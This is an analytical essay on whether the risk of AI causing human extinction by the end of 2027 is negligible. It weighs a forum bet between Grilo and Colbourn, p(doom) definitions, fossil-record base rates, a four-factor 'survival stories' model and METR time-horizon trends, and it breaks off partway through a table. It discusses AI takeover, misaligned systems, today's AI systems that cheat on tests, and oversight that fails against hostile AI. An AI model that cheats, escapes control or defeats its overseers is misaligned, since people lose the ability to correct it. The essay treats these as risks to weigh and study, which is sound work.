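# Is the risk that AI causes human extinction before the end of 2027 negligible?

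## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers believe that AI could kill everyone, and others believe that it almost certainly will not. Much of the dispute concerns dates. A risk that looks serious over fifty years can be tiny over the next year, so an estimate means little without a deadline. One deadline that people have argued over and bet on is 31 December 2027. How likely is it that AI will have killed everyone by then, and is that chance small enough to ignore safely?

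The end-of-2027 deadline comes from an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and effort. Greg Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, called for a global stop to the development of the most powerful AI. He thought that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do) was 0 to 5 years away, and that if it came, "doom" was about 90% likely. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had grown sceptical of spending money on such risks, commented on the post in April 2024. He called the chance of human extinction by the end of 2027 "basically negligible" and guessed it was around 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in ten million.

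Grilo derived the date from Colbourn's numbers because he wanted to offer him a bet. After another commenter pointed out that "0 to 5 years" could express anything from 51% confidence to certainty, Grilo settled on a 75% chance of AGI within five years, or 15% a year if spread evenly. With a 90% chance of doom given AGI, the chance of doom grows by 13.5 percentage points a year and reaches one half 3.7 years after April 2024, at the end of 2027. Grilo's own rate gives a chance of about four in ten million over the same period, so their estimates differed by a factor of more than a million.

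Neither of them said how small a chance must be to count as negligible, which depends partly on what someone proposes to do about the risk. Colbourn estimated that a 10% risk of doom means about a billion expected deaths. The same calculation with Grilo's rate and a population of eight billion gives about 800 expected deaths a year. John Halstead, another commenter, thought Colbourn's case for a stop would hold even if the risk given AGI were only 1%.

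On 17 April, Colbourn asked Grilo whether his confidence came mainly from thinking that AGI was very unlikely to arrive in that time, or that it was very unlikely to cause human extinction. Grilo gave a small probability for each. Colbourn was surprised that anyone could be so sure on that basis.

### Two ways to reach "negligible"

Colbourn's question separates two arguments that the risk is negligible. The timing argument is that advanced AI will not exist by the end of 2027. The survival argument is that even advanced AI would be unlikely to kill everyone. "Advanced AI" here means AI capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, and people disagree about how capable it would have to be.

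Anyone who relies on the timing argument alone has to reassess the risk every year, and should expect it to rise as the technology improves. The survival argument, if it is sound, applies as well to 2040 as to 2027. The two arguments also depend on different evidence. Measurements of how fast AI improves bear directly on the timing argument, while the survival argument depends on biology, logistics, what AI systems would try to do and how people would respond. The risk by the end of 2027 also depends on the lag, the time between the arrival of advanced AI and the extinction it might cause. If the lag is long enough, humanity would still exist at the end of 2027 even if a lethal system appeared that spring.

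Some people hold only one of these arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, relies only on timing. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population. That chance is far from negligible, but in the scenario he considers most likely, those systems arrive in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He does not rule out AGI by 2027, so his timeline makes the near-term risk small but not zero. A commenter in the 2026 forum discussion *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* made a much stronger claim about timing, calling the chance of AGI in 2026 "virtually zero".

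In the thread under Colbourn's post, the forum member titotal made the survival argument on its own. Titotal argued that if AGI arrives, it might stall at human level, cost too much to run, or be as buggy and unreliable as people are. Titotal thought extinction and utopia were both unlikely, with most of the probability somewhere in between. This reasoning does not depend on when AGI arrives.

Grilo holds both arguments. The person whose comment opens the 2026 discussion holds milder versions of them, putting the chance of AGI that year and the chance of doom given AGI at no more than 10% each. Multiplied together, those limits allow a risk of up to 1%, and the commenter still ranked AI risk among the most important problems to work on. The two arguments together lead to "negligible" only if each is strong enough.

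Colbourn accepted neither. He thought investment and computing power would bring AGI soon, and that safety required watertight solutions to all four of these problems: giving an AI system the right goal, making sure training instils it, preventing people from misusing the system, and coordinating many such systems and their owners. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the same thread that this was a vague intuition, not a worked-out argument. He said the same of the optimists' favourite points, such as that AGI systems will help people with a lot of tasks. Colbourn thought somebody could formalise his case, but Ngo replied that nobody had come close.

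### Which disaster

Human extinction means that no living humans remain. Some forecasting studies also count a population below 5,000 as extinction, a definition that would be met even if a few thousand people survived on a remote island. Grilo and Colbourn agreed in their exchange that they were arguing only about extinction.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With over eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths, but it could leave seven billion survivors. Colbourn distinguished catastrophe from extinction when discussing nuclear war, which he thought was fairly likely to cause a catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation but unlikely to kill everyone.

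Other terms concern control. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, which people may survive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from death in a statement in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. If people build superintelligence without more robust safety methods, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". His claim about deaths is much weaker than his claim about control, and it concerns most people, not all.

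Existential catastrophe, the widest term, means extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. A permanent dictatorship would qualify even if billions of people lived under it. In Grilo's view, human extinction would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. That dispute is about what is valuable and doesn't affect whether humans go extinct before the end of 2027.

AI could also lead to extinction without a takeover, if people used it to build and release a weapon and it did exactly as they asked. The probability of extinction could therefore be higher than the probability of takeover, although most arguments that AI could cause extinction involve a takeover.

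### Which AI

Definitions of AGI vary enough to change the answer to when it will arrive. Alexander defines it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has a question on "weak" AGI with four tests: passing for a human in conversation, answering SAT questions (the SAT is an American school exam), working out what pronouns in tricky sentences refer to, and playing an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*.

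The post behind the 2026 discussion used public forecasts of this kind to claim a 10% chance of AGI within the year, and called the situation an emergency. A critic replied that a company could train one network on those four tasks and meet the conditions with a system that threatens nobody. The author answered that the question requires a single unified system, and that such a system would be general enough to do AI research. It could then speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, until superintelligence arrived. In the end, the two nearly agreed that forecasts should focus on skill at AI research. But the critic had a fair point that a system could satisfy the existing question's wording without affecting the argument about timing.

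Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alexander splits it into two levels. The lower is AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The higher, which he names after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. The most important threshold for extinction is what he calls the point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate them. He makes this threshold more demanding by requiring that the AI also be able to survive without people, so it needs a plan for generating power and running its data centres once they are gone.

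Misalignment is the usual explanation of why an AI would try to cause human extinction. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The term covers trivial cases, such as a program that cheats on a test, as well as lethal ones, so evidence of misalignment in today's systems is not yet evidence that a future system would kill anyone.

### What a "p(doom)" measures

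People in the field often summarise their views as one number, called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or some other doomsday. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

The choice of definition can more than double the estimate, even when the underlying view of AI stays the same. Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%, in line with his estimate for AI systems that want to eliminate humanity. He also thinks that if they do not, there is a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, for instance under an abhorrent regime or through a war on the way to superintelligence. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so his estimate for existential catastrophe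 is about 44%.

A p(doom) estimate also depends on what it is conditional on. Colbourn's 90% is his p(doom) *given* AGI, written p(doom|AGI), and leaves open whether AGI will arrive. In the comments under Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Colbourn put the world at "maybe 60% doomed" overall and gave about 50% for the next five years. The three figures are consistent if he saw roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI never arrives, perhaps because governments stop it.

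Most p(doom) figures also lack a date. Alexander remarks that p(doom) calculations don't count delay as a benefit. If governments halted AI development tomorrow for thirty years and then let it resume under the same conditions, someone who expected the halt to solve nothing would barely change their p(doom), but their estimate of the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 would fall almost to zero. A high p(doom) is therefore compatible with a negligible risk by the end of 2027 and does not refute the timing argument.

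Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put his P(doom) at around 80% in a 2023 comment under Colbourn's post, without defining doom or giving a date by which it would happen. In September 2026, according to Axios, he gave odds for human extinction within the next decade. These two statements don't show whether he had become more or less worried.

Even a stated deadline can change when others report it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is three or four years away. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) describes industry insiders as warning of extermination "within the decade", which could mean by the end of this decade or within ten years. Axios wrote of a chance "in the next decade",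 which runs to 2036.

### From 2024 to December 2026

The question has become more pressing since Grilo and Colbourn argued over it. Coxon's resignation prompted public warnings from others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) describes a debate that intensified after several executives endorsed slowing development. Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (2026) reported that in late November a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, published a letter to his family that gave odds for the end of 2027 specifically. The time left until then has shrunk from more than three and a half years to about thirteen months. That strengthens the timing argument, because less can happen in that time, but AI has also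 improved a great deal since 2024. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, though he added that they might not.

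## How the two arguments combine into one estimate

The timing argument and the survival argument each concern one factor in a product. To estimate the risk by the end of 2027, take the thirteen months from December 2026 to December 2027 one at a time. For each month, estimate the chance that advanced AI first arrives in that month, and multiply it by the chance that an arrival in that month leads to everyone's death by 31 December 2027. Add up the thirteen products, then add the chance that weaker AI causes extinction by some other route. In symbols:

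P(extinction) = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₃d₁₃ + w

Each *a* is the chance that an advanced system arrives in a given month, each *d* is the chance that everyone dies before the end of 2027 if one arrives in that month, and *w* is the contribution of weaker AI. An advanced system that already exists unnoticed would count as arriving in the first month.

If, for illustration, *a* is 1% and *d* is one in 1,000 in every month, the sum is 13 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1.3 in 10,000. In reality *d* would fall as the deadline approached, because a system that arrived in November 2027 would have only a few weeks to kill everyone. An early arrival therefore adds more to the total than a late one.

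A reader can estimate two numbers instead of twenty-six. The sum of the monthly products equals the chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, times the average chance that it then kills everyone before the deadline. This average gives more weight to the months when AI is more likely to arrive. The timing argument implies that the first number is tiny. The survival argument implies that the second is tiny too, and the lag makes it smaller still.

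The remaining term, *w*, covers cases such as a group using a fairly weak AI system to help design a lethal virus, or a military system setting off a nuclear war by mistake. The timing argument gives no protection against AI that already exists. Everyone would still be dead in such cases, though one could argue that AI wasn't the cause. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, allows that if a weak system only slightly helped an already powerful terrorist organisation, it might be more natural to blame something other than AI.

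The size of *w* depends heavily on how often a catastrophe of this kind would kill everyone. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Colbourn agreed that it was low, though probably not that low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives a much higher figure for 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to human extinction, the risk that year was at least 3 in 10,000, about 50 million times Grilo's figure. The one in 1,000 is only a supposition, and 1962 was not a typical year. But on that supposition, if AI raised the chance of a nuclear war before 2028 by just one in 10,000, it would add one in ten million to the risk of extinction, as much as Grilo's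 estimate for a whole year.

### Why the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the two factors is valid even if they are related, as long as the second is estimated for the situation the first describes. It would be a mistake to apply a general opinion about how dangerous advanced AI would be, whenever it came, to advanced AI that arrives by the end of 2027, because a world where it arrives that soon probably differs in other ways too.

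One likely difference is the speed of progress. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives recursive self-improvement as a reason why AGI might come early and why much more capable systems might soon follow. He gives a 25% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses will follow within a year of AGI. That figure averages over all possible arrival dates for AGI. If AGI came in early 2027 because AI had begun to speed up its own development, the chance of a gap of less than a year would be higher than 25%, and safety researchers would have had less time to prepare.

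The dependence can also work in the opposite direction. Alexander thinks AI probably could not put humans past the point of no return unless it had spread through the economy to some degree. If such an AI arrived early, fewer factories, laboratories and government offices would already rely on AI, so it might be less able to kill everyone at first.

Alexander also shows how ignoring such links can distort an estimate. He put his p(doom) at 20% before he considered a pause in AI development realistic, and he now sees a 40% chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China. If a pause removed the danger and were unrelated to the other causes of doom, his p(doom) should fall to 60% of 20%, or 12%. He keeps it at about 20%, partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, since slower progress and early accidents would help both diplomats and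 safety researchers. He also thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, and his p(doom) has no deadline.

### Grilo's two factors

When Colbourn asked Grilo which of the two arguments he relied on, Grilo answered by guessing a 0.1% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance of human extinction if it did. Multiplying the two gives one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷.

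He used explosive growth as a stand-in for the arrival of advanced AI. He thought it very unlikely because of bottlenecks that, in his view, an economic model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson did not capture well. But he didn't estimate the two factors and then discover that they came to 10⁻⁷. He already had the total, and offered the factors as guesses consistent with it. They show what someone has to believe to hold his view, and they add no evidence for it. (They also cover the whole period to 2027, while his 10⁻⁷ was a yearly rate. That discrepancy is at most a factor of about four, which hardly matters in a dispute over a factor of a million.)

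Using economic growth as a stand-in causes a bigger problem. The product leaves out every case in which AI kills everyone without the economy first growing by 30%. Grilo puts the chance that such growth doesn't happen at 99.9%, so his total holds only if the risk without it is also below about one in ten million. Alexander's estimates suggest that this omission matters. He expects that once AI can do most knowledge work, it will take about ten years to actually do half of it, but only about four to surpass the top human geniuses. On those numbers, the most capable systems would exist in laboratories well before they transformed the economy.

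Suppose the first factor is much higher. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, meaning AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a lower bar than 30% growth. The second factor, the chance of extinction given arrival, would then have to be 4 in 10 million to keep the total at 1 in 10 million. This table uses the same division to show how low the second factor must be for each total.

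| Chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027 | For a total of 1 in 10 million | For a total of 1 in 100,000 | For a total of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | certainty |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 25% | 4 in 10 million | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250 |

An estimate of 4 in 10 million requires extreme confidence that AI won't cause extinction before 2028. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. With that figure, the total is 4 in 10 million only if the chance that AI passes that point and kills everyone before 2028, given AGI by then, is no more than 2 in a million. The lag might make it that small. But someone who accepts a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 needs a very strong argument about the lag, or about what AI would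 want, to keep Grilo's total. A total of one in 1,000 is far easier to defend.

### How small is negligible?

Whether a risk of one in ten million is negligible depends on the threshold. For any one person the risk is trivial. Even if it recurred every year, it would add up to less than one chance in 100,000 over an eighty-year life. But it is a risk of everyone dying at once, which is why it amounts to 800 expected deaths a year.

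Physicists ran into this problem around 2000, when some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could destroy the Earth. They feared it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called the experiment safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. A second group had written that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

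Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with how governments already treat radiation hazards. Even with very risk-tolerant assumptions and no value placed on future generations, he arrived at about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. With today's population, that is one expected death every 125,000 years. Kent inferred this limit from policy on much smaller accidents, and no regulator has set it for human extinction. He noted that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a global catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

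People have proposed or implied far looser limits. According to an interview that Kent cites, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb and the calculations of this danger, suspected that Compton had made up the figure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) used a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider, only as an example. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that allowed a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million.

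Grilo's yearly rate is one-thirtieth of Compton's limit and slightly below the rate Ord and colleagues used as an example. It is a hundred million times larger than Kent's. So even people who accept his number could disagree about whether it is negligible.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm acting would do. Physicists can cancel an experiment without much harm to anyone else, but a worldwide halt to AI development would forgo whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. It is therefore reasonable to require a higher risk to justify a halt than to justify a cheap safety test. Kent wanted people, including experts with no stake in the project, to agree on thresholds before a hazardous project began. Otherwise those who want to go ahead can see how large the risk is and then decide that it is acceptable.

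### Four ways to survive

Grilo's estimate has two factors, while Cappelen and colleagues use four and reach much higher numbers. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and their paper describes two ways each could fail.

The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second premise fails if powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy it (oversight). These four "survival stories" divide the timing argument and the survival argument into two parts each.

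The paper calculates the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each way of surviving fails. The failures need not be independent, because each chance assumes that the earlier ways have already failed. The paper compares this to tossing up to four biased coins in a row, where the first heads saves humanity and four tails mean doom. It then calculates what several invented characters with different opinions should conclude.

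| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle columns give the chance that each way of surviving succeeds if the ones before it have failed. The strong optimist's and the pessimist's probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. (The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to their chances of survival, which are 99.99% and 34% and differ only by a factor of three.) Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, because each way of surviving faces serious objections, and they conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. To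 stay below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of succeeding if both plateaus fail.

None of these results applies directly to the end of 2027, because the paper covers a few thousand years and its "doom" includes a population collapse short of extinction and a loss of human autonomy. All four ways of surviving are easier over thirteen months. A technical barrier only has to hold until January 2028, and a temporary pause works as well as a permanent ban. The paper's case against oversight depends heavily on small risks building up over time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years, but a 99.9% chance of lasting the next thirteen months. The lag also provides a fifth way to survive, which the paper didn't need to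 include because a ten-year delay makes no difference over millennia.

Their method therefore supports Grilo more than their conclusion does. To get a total of one in ten million from four factors, each way of surviving needs a 98.2% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed. If the lag counts as a fifth factor, each needs only 96%. Many people would give numbers like those for the next thirteen months without sounding fanatical.

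The difficulty is that each safeguard has to be judged "once the earlier ones have failed". People may not have a 98.2% chance of detecting and disabling an AI that has hostile goals, because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, the conflicts of interest that make alignment hard also make oversight hard. Suppose the chance of successful oversight is only 50% with hostile AI, while the other three chances stay at 98.2%. The total risk becomes about 28 times higher, or nearly 3 in a million. Most people judge each safeguard under normal conditions, and it takes more effort to imagine a world in which three have already failed and then judge the fourth.

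### Where very small estimates start

Grilo based his estimate of one in ten million on the fossil record. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, so its average chance of dying out in a given year is roughly one in a million. Grilo took this as his base rate, a starting estimate drawn from how often such events have happened in the past. No argument had convinced him that the risk to humans was much higher, and he wanted to see a detailed quantitative model. He then divided the base rate by ten because he thought humans had tight control of AI development.

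Later he guessed an even lower risk of human extinction, one in ten million over ten years. He reasoned that humans live all over the globe, and that climate change and competition from other species, the usual causes of mammal extinctions, threaten them much less. But competition from a more capable species is the closest thing in the fossil record to what people fear from advanced AI. Dismissing that threat requires some other reason to think that AI won't outcompete humans.

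Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the fossil record more rigorously. They assumed that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes give humanity a constant yearly chance of extinction, μ, so the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were above one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A less strict test rules out any rate that would give humanity less than a 10% chance of lasting that long, which lowers the limit to one in 87,000. Applying the same test to the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers it to one in 870,000.

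Only survivors can look back at their own history, so a long record could just reflect luck. Accounting for this in several models changed the paper's limits by less than a factor of two, except under the assumption that humans could hardly have become capable of science any sooner than they did.

They also compared their limits with mammal extinction rates, which range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. Other scientists have criticised the method behind the lowest figures. Grilo's one in a million is a fair choice from that range.

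However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that this range covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. They offer no such guarantee about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change, and they name artificial general intelligence among the technologies whose risks people should be cautious about dismissing. Applying their method to the four years since the release of ChatGPT reveals very little, because four years of survival rule out only a yearly risk above 44%, even by their less strict test.

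Colbourn made much the same objection to Grilo. He wrote that there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years, so the lifespan of mammal species was hardly relevant. He thought a better comparison was what *Homo sapiens* did to other, less intelligent hominids.

There are reasons to adjust the base rate both down and up. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across many different environments, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and outpace people's ability to learn and respond. No other mammal has the protection that humans get from living in so many environments and being able to learn and respond this way. But the review also predicts that new technology will make more devastating weapons possible, a threat no other mammal has had to face.

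In his reply to Colbourn, Grilo said he liked a broader set of comparisons. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, had collected what forecasters call reference classes, groups of past events that resemble the one in question, and used them to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The results depend enormously on the class:

- When a newly capable species arrives, what share of the others die out? His estimates for this class ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%.
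- For threatening inventions in general, he got an average of 3.9%. Since no invention has yet wiped out humanity, this rests almost entirely on the assumption he started from. With that assumption, ten threatening inventions and no extinction give a risk of 4.5% for the next one, and a hundred give 0.5%.
- For other things that people have seriously suggested could kill everyone, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, the average was about 0.005%.

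Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. Spreading those averages evenly over the years from 2023 gives a chance of between 7 in a million and 9 in 10,000 for the next thirteen months, roughly 70 to 9,000 times Grilo's yearly rate. An even spread is crude, because the risk would be concentrated in the years after advanced AI arrived. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and did not recommend his numbers as the final word.

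He also looked into Colbourn's comparison with other hominids and found it weaker than it sounds. Of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, he thought perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, and he read the literature as mostly blaming climate change for the rest. One in 18 is 5.6%, close to his average for newly capable species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, however, think our lineage probably drove several hominin species to extinction. Either way, this reference class gives a risk of a few per cent or more *if* AI comes to stand to humans as humans stood to their relatives, but it is not evidence about whether that will happen by the end of 2027.

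So base rates don't settle the dispute. The mammal record gives tiny probabilities because it contains almost no examples of the danger in question. Comparisons that include something like it give probabilities in the percent range, but mostly over decades and from thin evidence. A very small estimate for the end of 2027 can still be right, but it has to be supported by evidence about AI, not by how long mammal species last.

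### When the argument itself may be wrong

There is a general reason to distrust very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues ask what you should believe when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, and the report's one in a billion hardly matters. If the catastrophe happened, the likeliest explanation by far would be a mistake in the report.

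One in 1,000 is a modest allowance for mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. High stakes don't prevent errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they hadn't accounted for how much one form of lithium would contribute. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years before other researchers found a gap in its safety argument. The risk still looked tiny after they filled the gap, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

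Physicists have nevertheless offered some extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper contrasts this with a remark the physicist Lisa Randall made in another context, that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much larger than the predicted risk.

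Grilo's estimate is less well supported than the collider reports. His arithmetic is trivial, so any flaw would have to be in his premises, which are that the history of mammals is a good guide to the risk from AI and that human control cuts the risk by a factor of ten. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His result was far too low because he didn't know that radioactive decay produces heat. Colbourn similarly objects that the mammal record leaves out the main source of danger.

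If there is a 10% chance that Grilo's premises are badly wrong, and in that case a one-in-1,000 chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2027, the total risk is one in 10,000, a thousand times his yearly rate. For the total to stay within a factor of two of his rate, the risk if his premises are wrong would have to be no more than about one in a million.

He might believe that. The formula doesn't determine the risk if the argument is flawed, and people disagree most about that risk. Ord and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the collider, where few would claim to know what value to use. They also acknowledge limits to their own argument. People can trust tiny probabilities when they understand the mechanism completely, as with a lottery. And nobody needs to worry that dropping a pencil will end the world, since not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. But nobody understands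 AI as well as a lottery, and, unlike with the pencil, serious researchers believe in proposed mechanisms by which AI could cause disaster.

The argument doesn't help Colbourn much either. It applies to both extremely high and extremely low probabilities, so it lowers his 90% chance of doom given AGI. Allowing for mistakes can raise an estimate from one in ten million to one in 10,000, but it can't raise it to one in two without a strong independent reason to expect disaster.

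The best protection against a flaw in one argument is a second argument that doesn't share it. Mangano and his co-author argued that any black holes the Large Hadron Collider produced would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge as a dangerous one would have to, and that the survival of old, dense stars ruled out most of the remaining danger. All three arguments would have to fail for there to be much danger.

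In the same way, if either the timing argument or the survival argument is badly wrong, the other could still keep the estimate low. If each has a one-in-20 chance of being badly wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are badly wrong is one in 400. But one surprise could make both wrong. If AI began to improve itself far faster than expected, it would arrive sooner and be harder to stop. With a shared cause like this, the chance that both arguments fail could be close to one in 20. Suppose that if both fail, the chance of extinction before 2028 is one in 1,000. The risk is then 2.5 in a million if the failures are unrelated and up to 50 in a million if they have the same cause, compared with Grilo's figure of one in ten million a year.

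## Whether AI could become capable enough by the end of 2027

The timing argument works only if advanced AI stays out of reach for another thirteen months. People who argue about AI timelines usually have one of five thresholds in mind. From roughly the lowest to the highest, they are:

- An automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.
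- An automated AI researcher. The same group sets a high bar in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- AGI. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is unusually demanding. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It may cost no more than five times as much as the human.
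- Superintelligence.
- Growth of 30% in a single year for the world economy, which Grilo used as his stand-in for advanced AI.

An extinction argument requires AI that humans could no longer stop, past what Scott Alexander calls the point of no return. None of these thresholds matches that point exactly. Superintelligence would probably be enough. AGI might not be, and it might not be necessary either, since a system could be excellent at hacking and biology but poor at accounting. The economy doesn't have to boom first. An automated coder wouldn't threaten human survival just by writing code, but it could speed up the work that leads to the higher thresholds. The timing argument therefore depends on whether AI research becomes automated early enough in 2027 for the resulting systems to pass the point of no return before the year ends.

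### METR's time horizons

The most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's *time horizon*. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and records how often the system succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. The curve has roughly this form:

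p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. The horizon refers to human working time, and the AI may finish much sooner.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results for successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more.

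METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The latest value comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

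The table extends the series by assuming a constant doubling time of either four months, which is close to the recent rate, or seven months, which is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. It also extends the horizon at 80% success, which the Forecasting Research Institute gives as 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos.

| Starting point | End of 2027, doubling every 4 months | End of 2027, doubling every 7 months |
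|---|---|---|
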